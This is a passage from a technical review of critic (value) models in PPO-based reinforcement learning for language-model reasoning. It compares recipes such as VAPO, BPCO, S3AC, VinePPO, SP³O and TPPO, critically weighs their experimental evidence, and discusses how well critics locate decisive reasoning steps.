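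The 15-point drop is weaker evidence for adapting lambda to length. The comparison run presumably used the baseline's fixed lambda of 0.95, so the gain could come from a higher lambda on long responses rather than from varying lambda with length. A run with lambda fixed at 0.998 would have separated the two explanations.

### The theoretical criticism of VAPO

In *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO*, Shao and Cheng (2025) doubt that VAPO can assign credit to individual steps in long reasoning. They present no experiments, and their arguments vary in quality.

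With VAPO's alpha, the first token's advantage depends almost entirely on the critic's predictions, whatever the response length. Lambda approaches 1 as responses get longer, but the decay runs over proportionally more tokens, so the two effects cancel. The derivation above therefore contradicts the argument that lambda's approach to 1 makes the advantages for very long responses "gravitate towards a Monte Carlo-like form", meaning the observed score minus a baseline.

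Shao and Cheng also object that using a single final score as the target for every prefix gives little information about which steps mattered. This is true of one response, but a critic trained on enough responses can still learn which prefixes are better, as in the word problem with the right and wrong equations.

Their most plausible point is that neural networks tend to learn smooth functions, whereas one faulty step can make the chance of success drop suddenly. A critic might therefore smooth over the steps that matter most. Li and colleagues support this with their finding that critics' predictions often stay nearly flat while the true values change sharply, but they measured critics in general rather than VAPO's.

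In an earlier paper with the same title, Shao, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ask whether the formula for lambda is optimal or just a well-tuned heuristic, and warn that results may be sensitive to alpha. They report no measurements either, but later teams chose alphas up to 30 times as large as VAPO's, which suggests that the best value varies.

### Six changes tested one at a time

Qi and colleagues built their recipe, Best Practice Critic Optimization (BPCO), by adding one change at a time. They started from a distilled reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and trained it on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve. A model trained with a sound method should get nearly all of these right, so failure points to the optimization rather than the difficulty of the problems. Each run had 1,500 iterations of 1,024 responses. The team also tracked accuracy on AIME 2025, because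 fitting such a small dataset can harm performance elsewhere.

When Qi and colleagues trained with PPO and set both lambdas to 1, the training reward rose and then collapsed. PPO's clipping limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, so with a limit of 20%, a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one at 0.8 can rise to 0.96. They then limited the change in the probability itself, by the same amount for every token, and training became stable. Since a critic can't bias the gradient when the actor lambda is 1, the collapse probably came from the policy update.

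They then lowered both lambdas to 0.99, and training became unstable again. They kept 0.99 instead of going back to 1, because it lets the critic's errors into the policy's advantages and so serves as a stress test for the next changes.

**Bounded values.** A linear value head can output any number, even if scores are always 0 or 1. In the unstable run, the critic's predictions did leave this range. The remedy was to pass the head's output $z$ through an arctangent:

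$$\hat V = R_{\min} + (R_{\max} - R_{\min})\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan z\right)$$

When scores are either 0 or 1, an output of 0 gives a prediction of 0.5, and an output of 10 gives 0.97. The true value is an average of possible scores, so it always lies between 0 and 1, and the bound rules out only impossible predictions. With the bound, the training reward approached 1.

The logistic function, the usual way to turn a number into a probability, would also keep predictions between 0 and 1, but the arctangent flattens out more slowly. At an output of 10, its slope is about 70 times that of the logistic function, so under a squared-error loss the critic can recover more easily from an extreme mistake.

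The critic's targets still used a lambda of 0.99, so they included the critic's own predictions. Setting the critic's lambda to 1, as Yuan and colleagues had done, made the final score the target, and training became faster and more stable.

This step also showed how explained variance can mislead. Measured against the bootstrapped targets, it quickly rose close to 1 because those targets were mostly copies of the critic's own recent predictions, yet policy training remained unstable. Once the final score was the target, explained variance fell to a believable level and measured how well the critic predicted that score.

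**Raw advantages.** Next, the team removed batch-wise advantage normalization. The training reward was about the same, but accuracy on AIME 2025 improved. The largest advantages now stayed small as the policy approached a perfect score, whereas normalization had made them grow by dividing them by a shrinking standard deviation.

The critic is only needed during training, so its input can include information that the policy doesn't get. Adding the correct answer to the critic's input sped up training and raised explained variance. AIME 2025 accuracy also rose faster, but it peaked earlier and then declined, a sign of overfitting to the 1,460 training problems.

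**Length-dependent lambda.** For the last step, Qi and colleagues again left out the reference answers and compared three settings of the actor lambda. A fixed lambda of 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but accuracy on AIME 2025 peaked early and then fell. A lambda of 1 avoided the decline but learned more slowly. The length-dependent rule with an alpha of 0.4 learned faster than a lambda of 1 and overfitted less than a lambda of 0.99.

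Each result depends on the changes made before it. For instance, the team tested bounded values when the critic was still learning from its own predictions, so an impossible prediction could feed into later targets. The bound might have mattered less once the critic learned from final scores instead, but a larger experiment that removed only the bound from the full recipe showed that the bound still helped.

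### BPCO in larger runs

In the larger experiment, Qi and colleagues trained the same model on about 40,300 mathematics problems, with responses of up to 24,000 tokens. They compared their recipe, BPCO, with two baselines. One used a critic with final-score targets and a length-dependent lambda, but with unbounded values and normalized advantages. The other used no critic and sampled 16 responses per prompt, on fewer prompts to keep the total number of responses equal. All three methods used the new clipping rule. BPCO did better than both baselines on the training problems and on AIME 2025, and its critic had a higher explained variance than the baseline critic throughout.

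Removing the bound slowed training and lowered AIME accuracy. Putting normalization back made only a modest difference, which fits the explanation from the small test, because the policy was still far from perfect and its advantages hadn't yet become small. Showing the critic the reference answer now helped on both measures, with no early decline. Official solutions also helped somewhat, although they were available for fewer than a fifth of the problems.

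On two mixture-of-experts models with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active per token, BPCO again beat the baseline with a critic. It beat the critic-free baseline on one model and roughly matched it on the other. When a language model graded open-ended answers against a rubric written for each prompt, BPCO learned faster than the critic-free baseline, which eventually caught up. Giving the critic the rubric made it more accurate, as measured by explained variance, but did not improve the policy.

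Warming up the critic brought no benefit in the small test, but the critic's task there was unusually easy. It saw about 1,050 responses to each problem over the run and could learn within a few iterations which problems were hard. Qi and colleagues warmed up the critic for 15 iterations in all of the larger runs.

### Classification instead of regression

Another way to keep values in range is to have the critic output probabilities. *Start Classifying* (2026) divides the range of possible returns into 101 bins, and the critic gives a probability to each. PPO then uses the average of the bin centers, weighted by these probabilities, as an ordinary value prediction:

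$$\hat V(s) = \sum_i p_i(s)\, z_i$$

For training, the method replaces each target with a narrow bell curve centered on it, so neighbouring bins also get some probability. The loss is cross-entropy, as in ordinary language model training. The GAE calculation and the policy update don't change.

With enough data and perfect optimization, squared error and cross-entropy lead to the same values, so the reason to try cross-entropy is practical. With squared error on one number, each example can push the network's last hidden state in only one direction, while a critic with many outputs can push it in several. Smoothed targets also discourage extreme predictions. *Start Classifying* presents both only as possible explanations.

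The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of critic on mathematics problems and tested it on five competition sets. The first column is the average accuracy over 256 attempts, and the second is the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts.

| Method | Average accuracy | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO (no critic) | 16.00 | 42.34 |
| PPO with squared error | 15.88 | 38.48 |
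| Two bins, for success and failure | 15.50 | 45.67 |
| 101 bins, all probability on the nearest | 14.86 | 43.55 |
| 101 bins, probability split between the nearest two | 17.55 | 45.00 |
| 101 bins, bell-curve targets | 18.74 | 48.06 |

The bell-curve critic ranked first on both measures. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, also improved, from 15.33 to 17.18. On questions that required a search engine, average accuracy rose from 44.9% to 47.1%.

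The controls make it unclear how much of the gain in average accuracy comes from the method. With a lambda of 1 and scores of 0 or 1, every target was 0 or 1. A 101-bin critic whose targets put all the probability on the nearest bin therefore trains toward only two bins, which makes it almost the same as the two-bin critic. Splitting the probability between the nearest two bins involves at most four. These three critics should behave very similarly, yet their average accuracies differ by up to 2.7 points, almost as much as the 2.9-point gain over squared error. Differences between individual training runs may therefore be large. The gain in problems solved at least once is more convincing, because all four classification critics improved on squared error by at least five points.

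The critics' predictions provide more direct evidence. The researchers estimated the true chance of success for 7,680 prefixes of solutions to AIME 2024 problems by sampling 256 completions of each. The bell-curve critic's Brier score, a squared-error measure for probability forecasts, was 19% lower than the squared-error critic's. The gap was largest on prefixes likely to fail, where the squared-error critic was too optimistic.

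This optimism shifted the advantages. With the squared-error critic, the average advantage was −0.60 for tokens in failed responses and +0.23 for tokens in successful ones. With the bell-curve critic, both averages had a magnitude of about 0.46. *Start Classifying* treats this symmetry as a sign of quality, but an exact critic would produce symmetric averages only if successful and failed responses contributed the same number of tokens. If successful responses contributed a third of the tokens, their average advantage should have twice the magnitude of the average for failed ones.

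Subtracting the mean during batch normalization can remove such an asymmetry, although the paper also claims that normalization doesn't. If successes and failures contribute equally many tokens, subtracting the mean turns −0.60 and +0.23 into −0.41 and +0.41. Dividing by the standard deviation alone wouldn't remove the asymmetry. Normalization can therefore partly make up for a critic that is too optimistic overall, a benefit that Qi and colleagues don't mention in their objections to it.

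### Critics with privileged information

Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, studied critics with extra inputs in more detail and set out when such inputs are safe. Let $z_t$ be the extra information available to the critic when it evaluates token $t$. A baseline that uses it leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged if

$$z_t \perp a_t \mid s_t$$

This means that, given the prefix, the extra information $z_t$ doesn't help predict which token the policy will sample next. The earlier proof about baselines still works because the policy's next-token probabilities don't depend on $z_t$, so their gradients still sum to zero. The condition is sufficient but not necessary.

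A reference answer meets the condition because it is fixed before the policy generates anything, and other responses to the same prompt, with their scores, meet it because they are sampled independently. The response's own later tokens and final score do not meet it. A critic given the final score would leave the policy nothing to learn from, as would one that had memorized the batch. When the actor's lambda is below 1, the critic's later predictions can still introduce bias, even if the critic uses only permitted information.

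A reference answer lets the critic judge whether the policy is on track without solving the problem itself. In theory, a critic with more information can predict at least as well as one with less, but a reference answer leaves the best possible predictions unchanged because the prompt already determines the answer, and therefore the policy's chance of success from any prefix.

Venkatraman and colleagues tested this with a four-billion-parameter Qwen model in four settings. They compared the model's average training reward when it was trained with a group-average baseline, an ordinary critic or a privileged critic.

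| Task | Responses per prompt | What the privileged critic saw | Runs per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short reasoning puzzles | 1 | Correct answer | 2 |
| Short reasoning puzzles | 8 | Correct answer | 2 |
| Predicting program inputs and outputs | 4 | The other three responses and their scores | 3 |
| Sudoku, one cell per turn | 4 | Solved grid | 3 |

The privileged critic reached the highest reward in all four settings. The first setting had no group baseline, which needs several responses per prompt. The gain over the ordinary critic was largest on Sudoku, where judging a half-filled grid without privileged information means solving most of the puzzle, and smallest on the puzzles with eight responses per prompt. The gains in explained variance followed the same pattern. Both lambdas were 1, so the privileged information could help only by making the baseline more accurate. These results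 are for training reward, so they don't show whether privileged critics cause the overfitting that Qi and colleagues saw on their small dataset.

In the Sudoku experiment, the ordinary critic did much worse than the group average. It had a random value head and only 20 warm-up steps, so its early predictions were poor. To guard against this, Venkatraman and colleagues propose TETHER, which mixes the two baselines:

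$$b_t = (1-\rho)\, B + \rho\, \hat V(s_t)$$

Here $B$ is the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. The weight $\rho$ starts at 0. After each batch, the code finds the weight that would have best predicted that batch's scores and moves $\rho$ slightly toward it. The new weight is used only from the next batch on, because otherwise the baseline would depend on the scores it is compared with.

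TETHER achieved a higher reward than the ordinary critic on all four tasks tested, which included formal proofs. It beat the group average on two tasks, matched it on one, and did worse on Sudoku. The mixture also weakens the token-level signal. With lambda at 1, the difference in advantage between neighbouring tokens is $\rho$ times the change in the critic's prediction, so a $\rho$ of 0.5 halves this signal.

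### S3AC and the largest run

*S3AC*, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, focuses on preparing the critic, starting with its pretraining data. For a model with 35 billion parameters, only 5% of the initial policy's responses longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 62% after 1,600 steps of reinforcement learning. A critic pretrained only on the initial policy's responses may therefore learn to treat length itself as a sign of failure, which becomes wrong as the policy improves.

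Pretraining the critic on responses from policies of different strengths, instead of only the initial policy, raised the final average over seven benchmarks from 79.9 to 80.8. The broader dataset also had almost ten times as many tokens, so its size may explain part of this small gain.

Their second concern was the new value head. The gradient for its weights is the prediction error times the hidden state, but the gradient that reaches the rest of the network is the error times the head's small weights. In the first ten updates, the head's 2,048 parameters accounted for over 99% of the squared gradient norm. A common safeguard scales down the whole gradient if its norm exceeds 1, so the head's large gradient would also shrink the update to the rest of the network.

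The researchers tested two changes, and the evidence supports smaller initial weights for the value head but not a higher gradient limit. Reducing the spread of the initial weights from 0.01 to about 0.0005 lowered the early value loss from 0.72 to 0.45 and the final loss from 0.24 to 0.21. Starting from zeros worked almost as well. Raising the gradient limit from 1 to 10 cut the share of scaled-down updates from 99.7% to 12.5%, but the value loss stayed practically the same, at about 0.38 early on and 0.20 at the end. Removing the limit made no difference either.

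During reinforcement learning, the critic is trained at five times the policy's learning rate, with two passes over each batch. The critic lambda is 1, and the actor lambda follows the length-dependent rule with an alpha of 1.5.

The largest test used a model with 397 billion parameters. After 1,200 gradient steps, *S3AC* averaged 87.3 on five science, mathematics and visual reasoning benchmarks, compared with 85.1 for an improved version of GRPO, and it led on all five. Both methods sampled eight responses per prompt, so the GRPO baseline already adjusted for the difficulty of each prompt. Assigning credit within responses is therefore a plausible source of the gain. But the paper does not systematically check how much results vary between training runs, and its method took 27% to 40% more time per policy step across its experiments.

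The critic can also help choose the training prompts, because its prediction for a prompt alone estimates how hard the problem is. *S3AC* combines this prediction with the record of earlier attempts to estimate the policy's success rate $\hat p$, and accepts the prompt with a probability that rises with $4\hat p(1-\hat p)$. This favors problems that the policy solves about half the time. At 35 billion parameters, selecting prompts this way raised the average score from 79.0 to 80.5. The GRPO baseline, which chose prompts uniformly, scored 76.4, so about a third of the four-point lead came from prompt selection. The 397-billion-parameter run didn't use this selection method.

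### Where the recipes agree and conflict

| Recipe | Critic's start | Actor lambda | Critic lambda | Output range | Advantage normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *VAPO* | Reward model, then 50 warm-up steps | Length-dependent, alpha 0.05 | 1 | Not listed | Not listed |
| Qi and colleagues | No warm-up in the small test, 15 iterations in larger runs | Length-dependent, alpha 0.4 | 1 | Limited by an arctangent | None |
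| *Start Classifying* | Pretrained | 1 | 1 | Average over fixed bins | Not listed |
| Venkatraman and colleagues | Copy of the policy with a random value head, then 20 warm-up steps | 1 | 1 | 0 to 1 | Not listed |
| *S3AC* | Value head near zero, pretrained on several policies' responses | Length-dependent, alpha 1.5 | 1 | Unlimited | Not listed |

All five recipes train the critic on the final score. Three also restrict its predictions to a fixed range, and two of those use a classification loss. Venkatraman and colleagues found in early experiments that the classification loss was only a small improvement over squared error, so restricting the range may matter more than the choice of loss.

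The recipes differ most in the actor lambda. *Start Classifying* found that a lambda of 1 worked best, while an alpha of 0.4 worked best in Qi and colleagues' small test. In a side experiment on the reasoning puzzles, Venkatraman and colleagues compared a lambda of 1 with 0.999888, which gives the final residual a weight of 0.4 at the first token of an 8,192-token response. At that length, 0.999888 is equivalent to an alpha of about 1.1. The slightly lower lambda clearly improved the reward for both ordinary and privileged critics, though with only two runs each. The early comparisons of 0.95 with 1 tested nothing in between. A moderate amount of bootstrapping over a long distance can evidently work better than none, but the best amount probably depends on the critic's accuracy, which differs between recipes.

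The recipes also differ in how long they pretrain the critic. VAPO collapsed without pretraining, whereas Qi and colleagues trained without it in their small test. VAPO's critic starts from a reward model, so it has the value-initialization bias that pretraining is meant to remove, and from the first update onward, its alpha of 0.05 makes most advantages depend on the critic's predictions. A critic with a new value head near zero doesn't start with that bias, and with the actor lambda at or near 1, its poor early predictions mostly add noise.

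## How well critics locate the steps that decide the outcome

A critic can predict which responses will succeed without identifying which steps decided the outcome. Explained variance measures both abilities together, so several teams have tested directly whether critics can locate those steps. They cut a finished response partway through, have the policy complete it many times, and score the completions. The share that succeed is a Monte Carlo estimate of the prefix's value. Repeating this at several points shows where the chance of success rose or fell, and whether the critic's predictions changed in the same places.

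The test is simple to run on text, because returning to an earlier state only requires feeding the partial response back to the model, but it takes a lot of compute and its estimates are noisy. If the true value is $v$, an estimate from $K$ completions has a standard error of $\sqrt{v(1-v)/K}$. For a value of 0.5, this is 0.044 with 128 completions and 0.031 with 256. The standard error of the difference between two such estimates is about 1.4 times larger, so even 256 completions at each point can't reliably detect a change much smaller than 0.09. Single tokens rarely change the value that much, so these tests compare points many tokens apart.

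### VinePPO

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) ran an early version of the test in *VinePPO* while training DeepSeekMath, a seven-billion-parameter model, on the MATH problems. They split each solution into reasoning steps, mostly at line breaks and punctuation, and used 256 completions per step as the reference. Explained variance ranged from 0.7 to 0.9 across their tasks, which suggests a well-trained critic.

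The critic did much worse when compared with the Monte Carlo values. At best, about 65% of its predictions were within 0.05 of them. It often gave high values to prefixes that almost never led to a correct answer, and low values to prefixes that almost always did. In another test, the critic scored five possible next steps sampled from the same prefix. For most of training, it gave the best step the highest value about 20% of the time, which is the rate expected from random guessing.

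The critic's errors grew as solutions progressed. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that it memorized the early steps, which resemble its training data, and couldn't generalize to the more varied later steps. Training used 64 responses to each problem, which gave it many chances to memorize. Memorization would also account for the high explained variance, because a critic can score well on that measure just by estimating how hard each problem is.

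Their method, VinePPO, replaces the critic with sampling during training. The policy writes nine extra completions from the start of each reasoning step, and their average score is the value of that prefix. The advantage of a step is the change in value from the prefix before it, $s$, to the prefix after it, $s'$:

$$\hat A = \hat V_{\text{MC}}(s') - \hat V_{\text{MC}}(s)$$

All tokens in the step share this advantage. The nine-sample values were within 0.05 of the reference 70% to 90% of the time. If the true value is 0.5, the closest estimates nine completions can give are 4/9 and 5/9, both more than 0.05 away. Most of the accurate estimates must therefore come from prefixes where success or failure is almost certain, so the figure is weak evidence of accuracy on undecided prefixes.

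With the seven-billion-parameter model, VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer gradient steps. Each iteration took up to twice as long, but total training time still fell by a factor of about 1.5. With a 1.1-billion-parameter model, VinePPO needed 9 times fewer gradient steps. Each iteration took up to five times as long, but total training time fell by a factor of about 3. Accuracy improved as the number of completions per reasoning step rose from one to three to nine.

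Kazemnejad and colleagues argue that comparing VinePPO with PPO isolates the effect of better credit assignment, because the two methods differ only in how they estimate values. But their PPO runs used a lambda of 1, the best setting in their search, so every advantage included the noisy final score. If the value is 0.5 both before and after a step, the advantage has a variance of 0.25 with an exact critic and a lambda of 1, but only 0.056 with VinePPO. VinePPO would therefore have had less noise than PPO even if PPO's critic had been perfect. The experiment shows that precise credit assignment is valuable, but not how much of PPO's disadvantage came from the critic's mistakes.

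### Value flattening

Li and colleagues studied how critics' predictions change within a response. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on mathematics problems and evaluated 64 responses at 20 points each, one every 5% of the length. At the last point, the end of the response, the value is just the score. At each of the other 19, they estimated the value from 128 completions, then added 64 at a time until the 95% confidence interval extended no more than about 0.04 to either side or they reached 256 completions. Values near 0 or 1 need few completions to reach that margin, but for values near 0.5 the margin is still about 0.06 with all 256.

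The Monte Carlo values often jumped between neighbouring points while the critic's predictions barely moved, which Li and colleagues call value flattening. They chose their example responses for large jumps, but a plot of the changes between neighbouring points also shows predicted changes clustered near zero, whatever the size of the Monte Carlo changes. As training continued, the critic became better at distinguishing successful responses from failed ones, but a smaller share of the variation in its predictions occurred within responses.

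The critic's predictions also flattened in FrozenLake, a small maze game with random movement, so flattening isn't specific to language models. The predictions became smoother and less accurate as the researchers enlarged the maze without changing the training settings.

They propose two causes. The first comes from using the final score $R$ as the target at every prefix. If the predictions $v_t$ in a response have an average of $\bar v$, the average squared error splits into two parts:

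$$\operatorname{mean}_t\left[(R - v_t)^2\right] = (R - \bar v)^2 + \operatorname{Var}_t(v_t)$$

The first term depends only on the average prediction. The second is the variance of the predictions across the response, so it penalizes predictions that change within a response. If a response scores 1 and the critic predicts 0.4 and then 0.8, the loss is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20. Predicting 0.6 both times would eliminate the second term, leaving a loss of 0.16.

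This doesn't make a flat critic optimal, though. In the earlier word problem, the chance of success is 0.6 at the prompt, 0.8 after the right equation and 0.3 after a wrong one. Averaged over all responses, the two critics compare as follows:

| Critic | Error of the average prediction | Penalty on variation | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts 0.6 | 0.240 | 0 | 0.240 |
| Exact | 0.195 | 0.015 | 0.210 |

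The exact critic incurs the penalty, but it reduces the first term by more. The penalty can flatten predictions only if the critic doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones well enough to achieve that reduction. In that case, a flat prediction is partly justified by uncertainty.

The second proposed cause is overlap between the updates from neighbouring tokens. For the weights of the value head, the gradient from token $t$ is

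$$g_t = 2\,(v_t - R)\,h_t$$

where $h_t$ is the critic's hidden state. Neighbouring prefixes differ by a single token, so their hidden states and gradients are very similar. Li and colleagues measured this similarity and found that it stayed high throughout training but decreased with distance. Adding up thousands of nearly parallel gradients mostly moves the predictions for a whole stretch of text up or down together, with little effect on the differences within it.

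### Training the critic at three or four positions

To reduce both effects, Li and colleagues apply the value loss at only a few widely spaced positions. Their method, SP³O (sparse PPO), uses the positions 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each response, and adds one at 95% if the response has at least 6,144 tokens. The critic still predicts a value at every token, and the policy update doesn't change.

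| Model | Tests | PPO | GRPO | SP³O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Seven mathematics tests | 37.6 | 39.3 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Six general reasoning tests | 52.0 | 56.4 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Seven mathematics tests | 48.5 | 47.9 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Six general reasoning tests | 64.4 | 64.9 | 66.4 |

SP³O had the highest average in all four rows, but its gain over PPO was about eight points for the smaller model and two for the larger one. Ordinary PPO did worse than GRPO on the smaller model, so some of the eight-point gain may come from PPO's weak result there.

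SP³O's critic also had a lower squared error than PPO's after subtracting each response's average, by 36%, 11% and 21% at 30%, 60% and 90% of the response. SP³O trains the critic at these positions, so the figures don't measure its accuracy between them. In a few example profiles at all 20 points, the critic did follow the Monte Carlo values more closely than PPO's.

Changing where the critic trains had a large effect on the smaller model's mathematics average:

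| Positions with a value loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Every token | 37.6 |
| Three random positions | 36.6 |
| 20%, 50% and 80% | 44.7 |
| 30%, 60% and 90% | 44.1 |
| 30%, 60% and 90%, plus 95% in long responses | 45.6 |

The extra position near the end also reduced the rate of repetitive text from 18.3% to 1.1%. In a separate comparison, training at three, four or eight positions gave higher training rewards than training at 16 or 64, which did little better than training at every token. Results varied noticeably between runs.

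Neither proposed cause easily explains why random positions fail. Three random positions reduce the number of predictions under the variation penalty as much as three fixed ones do. They are also usually far apart. On average, the closest two are separated by an eighth of the response, or 1,000 tokens in a response of 8,000, so their gradients should overlap much less than those of neighbouring tokens. Using the same relative positions every time seems to matter, but the experiments don't show why.

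### Whether predictions move in the right direction

A critic with flat predictions could still rank tokens correctly if its small changes had the right sign. Wang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B-Base at five points during training. They took eight responses to each of 64 training prompts and made Monte Carlo estimates of the value at nine positions in each response, using 128 completions. They then checked whether the critic's prediction and the estimate moved in the same direction between neighbouring positions. For PPO's critic, the directions matched 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last. In one response, the false claim that an equation had only one solution lowered the chance of success by 0.99, while the critic's prediction rose by 0.04.

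Noise in the Monte Carlo values would keep even an exact critic below 100%, but it isn't the main reason for the poor result. In a related experiment with a fixed policy, leaving out changes no larger than one standard error raised an ordinary critic's accuracy only from 50.5% to 51.2%.

Their alternative, TPPO (tracking-value PPO), builds the critic around changes in value. It assumes that the final score is 0 or 1 and that gamma is 1, so a value is a probability of success. By Bayes' rule, the chance of success after token $a_t$ is

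$$V(s_{t+1}) = \frac{V(s_t)\,P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{success})}{P(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The chance of failure has the same form, with $1 - V(s_t)$ and the token's probability among failed responses. Dividing one by the other cancels the denominator:

$$\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1-V(s_{t+1})} = \frac{V(s_t)}{1-V(s_t)} \cdot \frac{P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{success})}{P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{failure})}$$

A token therefore multiplies the odds of success by the ratio of its frequency in successful continuations to its frequency in failed ones. In the first worked example, the prefix had a value of 0.6, or odds of 1.5. The policy chose "multiply" half the time and succeeded in 90% of those cases. That word appears in 75% of successful continuations (0.5 × 0.9 / 0.6) and 12.5% of failed ones (0.5 × 0.1 / 0.4). The ratio is 6, so the odds rise to 9 and the value to 0.9, which matches the 90% success rate.

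Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds at any prefix are those at the prompt plus one term for each token since. The TPPO critic copies this structure by adding up its outputs $f(s_i)$ and converting the sum into a probability with the logistic function $\sigma$:

$$\hat V(s_t) = \sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{t} f(s_i)\right)$$

Wang and colleagues train these values against the final score with a cross-entropy loss. The gradient of that loss with respect to the output at position $i$ is

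$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=i}^{T}\left(\hat V(s_t) - R\right)$$

so each output learns from the errors at its own position and all later ones. No target tells the critic how much an individual token should change the odds. Nor does the sum restrict what the critic can predict, since any sequence of probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 has log-odds that can be written as a starting value plus changes. What differs is how the critic learns and generalizes.

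For a fair comparison, three critics were trained on responses from the same fixed policy. The table shows how often each predicted the right direction.

| Critic | Loss | All nonzero changes | Changes above one standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Squared error | 50.5% | 51.2% |
| Ordinary, with a logistic output | Cross-entropy | 50.7% | 51.1% |
| TPPO | Cross-entropy | 52.7% | 53.9% |

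The cumulative critic was better, but only slightly above chance. Training policies with it produced much larger gains. With eight responses per prompt, the average score over seven mathematics tests rose from 34.6 to 41.6 for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 37.5 to 45.9 for Qwen3-8B-Base.

### Why small improvements in the critic accompany large gains

A two-point improvement in sign accuracy seems too small to explain gains of seven or eight points in the policy's accuracy. The main experiments also used a lambda of 1, which makes the critic's later predictions cancel out of each advantage. The critic's errors then don't change the expected gradient for the first update on each batch, so better tracking can help only indirectly, for example by reducing noise.

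Sign accuracy also ignores much of what makes a good baseline, including the size of each change and whether the prediction is at the right level. On responses to AIME problems, TPPO's predictions had a smaller average error than PPO's at every position tested. The level can matter even when sign accuracy doesn't improve. Giving the ordinary critic a logistic output and a cross-entropy loss hardly changed its sign accuracy but improved the policy. TPPO performed even better, but it did much worse when squared error replaced cross-entropy, so the cumulative sum isn't enough by itself.

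The improvement in level probably doesn't begin at the prompt. TPPO's first output had an average of −0.027 and a standard deviation of 0.005, which corresponds to a prediction of about 0.49 with almost no variation. If these figures describe different prompts, the critic starts with nearly the same prediction for easy and hard problems and must use the response to distinguish them.

Wang and colleagues offer another explanation, that TPPO produces better advantages. They compared the sign of each advantage with that of a reference advantage that used the Monte Carlo value as the baseline. At the last four checkpoints, TPPO's signs matched the reference 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's. However, this measure may reflect the policy more than the critic. TPPO's predictions are always between 0 and 1, so its advantages are positive in correct responses and negative in incorrect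 ones. The reference has the same sign unless all 128 completions received the same score as the original response, in which case it is zero and counts as a disagreement. TPPO's agreement rate is therefore the share of prefixes where at least one completion scored differently from the original response.

Another of the paper's measurements supports this interpretation. The gain in advantage sign accuracy is close to the difference between the two policies in how often the Monte Carlo value changed at all between neighbouring positions:

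| Training step | Gain in advantage sign accuracy (points) | Difference in share of intervals with any change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 15.3 | 13.8 |
| 300 | 16.6 | 14.8 |
| 400 | 19.9 | 19.8 |
| 500 | 19.4 | 18.9 |

By the end, the value didn't change in about half of the intervals in PPO's responses, compared with a third of those in TPPO's. PPO's policy seems to have more often reached prefixes from which its completions all succeeded or all failed. Consistent with this, the paper also found that the entropy of PPO's policy, a measure of how varied its choices are, fell faster. Much of TPPO's gain may come from preserving variety for longer, which would leave the policy more to learn from. This is only a hypothesis, since a policy could also stay varied because it is learning better for some other reason.

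The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. Li and colleagues started from the same Qwen3-8B-Base model and used nearly the same seven mathematics tests, and their ordinary PPO run scored 48.5, higher than TPPO's 45.9. The two studies trained on different problems, so the scores aren't a direct comparison of the methods, but they suggest that Wang and colleagues' PPO baseline could have been improved considerably without better credit assignment.

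### Critics that reason before they score

An ordinary critic has to judge a partial solution in one forward pass. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) argues that this may be too little computation, because predicting whether a solution will succeed can require working through much of the remaining problem. It cites results from complexity theory showing that, if a widely believed conjecture holds, a fixed-depth transformer cannot compute some value functions in one pass. These results concern specially constructed problems, so they don't show that this limitation explains critics' errors on ordinary mathematics.

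In one experiment, Qwen3-8B-Base was frozen as the policy, and ordinary critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters were trained to predict its success, using ten random seeds for each size. The larger critics were hardly more accurate than the smaller ones, and results varied sharply between seeds. Critics that wrote out their reasoning before predicting were more accurate than ordinary critics at every size, improved as they grew, and varied less between seeds.

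This generative critic reads the problem and the partial solution, along with the policy's size and average success rate. It reasons in words and gives a whole number from 0 to 10, which the code divides by 10. In training, it first learns to imitate reasoning written by GPT-5. Reinforcement learning then rewards each prediction $\hat v$ with $1 - (R - \hat v)^2$, where $R$ is the observed score. Of the 11 possible predictions, the one closest to the true value earns the highest reward on average.

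Accurate predictions depended on learning how the particular policy behaves. GPT-5 had a mean squared error of 0.129, even when given the policy's size and success rate. An eight-billion-parameter critic had an error of 0.137 after being trained to imitate GPT-5's reasoning, and reinforcement learning reduced it to 0.051. GPT-5 is presumably better at mathematics, but the critic's task is to predict what a weaker model will do next.

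The researchers also tested whether critics could pick the best of several possible next segments:

| Candidates | Random choice | Ordinary critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 71% |
| 4 | 25% | 39% | 49% |
| 8 | 13% | 20% | 33% |

The ordinary critic did better here than in Kazemnejad and colleagues' test. The two results aren't directly comparable, but one difference is that this critic had trained on a frozen policy, while theirs had to follow a changing one. Even the generative critic failed to pick the best of eight segments two-thirds of the time, although some of the others were probably almost as good.

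The generative critic improved the policy modestly. Its average score over six mathematics tests was 51.9, compared with 50.4 for value-calibrated PPO and 50.2 for GRPO. It also did better in repeated runs, and its advantage was still growing late in training, but each iteration took about 2.1 times as much compute as standard PPO. The generative critic's clear improvement in ranking came with a gain of 1.5 points over value-calibrated PPO, whereas TPPO's small improvement in sign accuracy came with a gain of more than eight. The size of a critic's improvement on such measures apparently doesn't predict how much the policy will benefit.

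### Bootstrapping at segment boundaries

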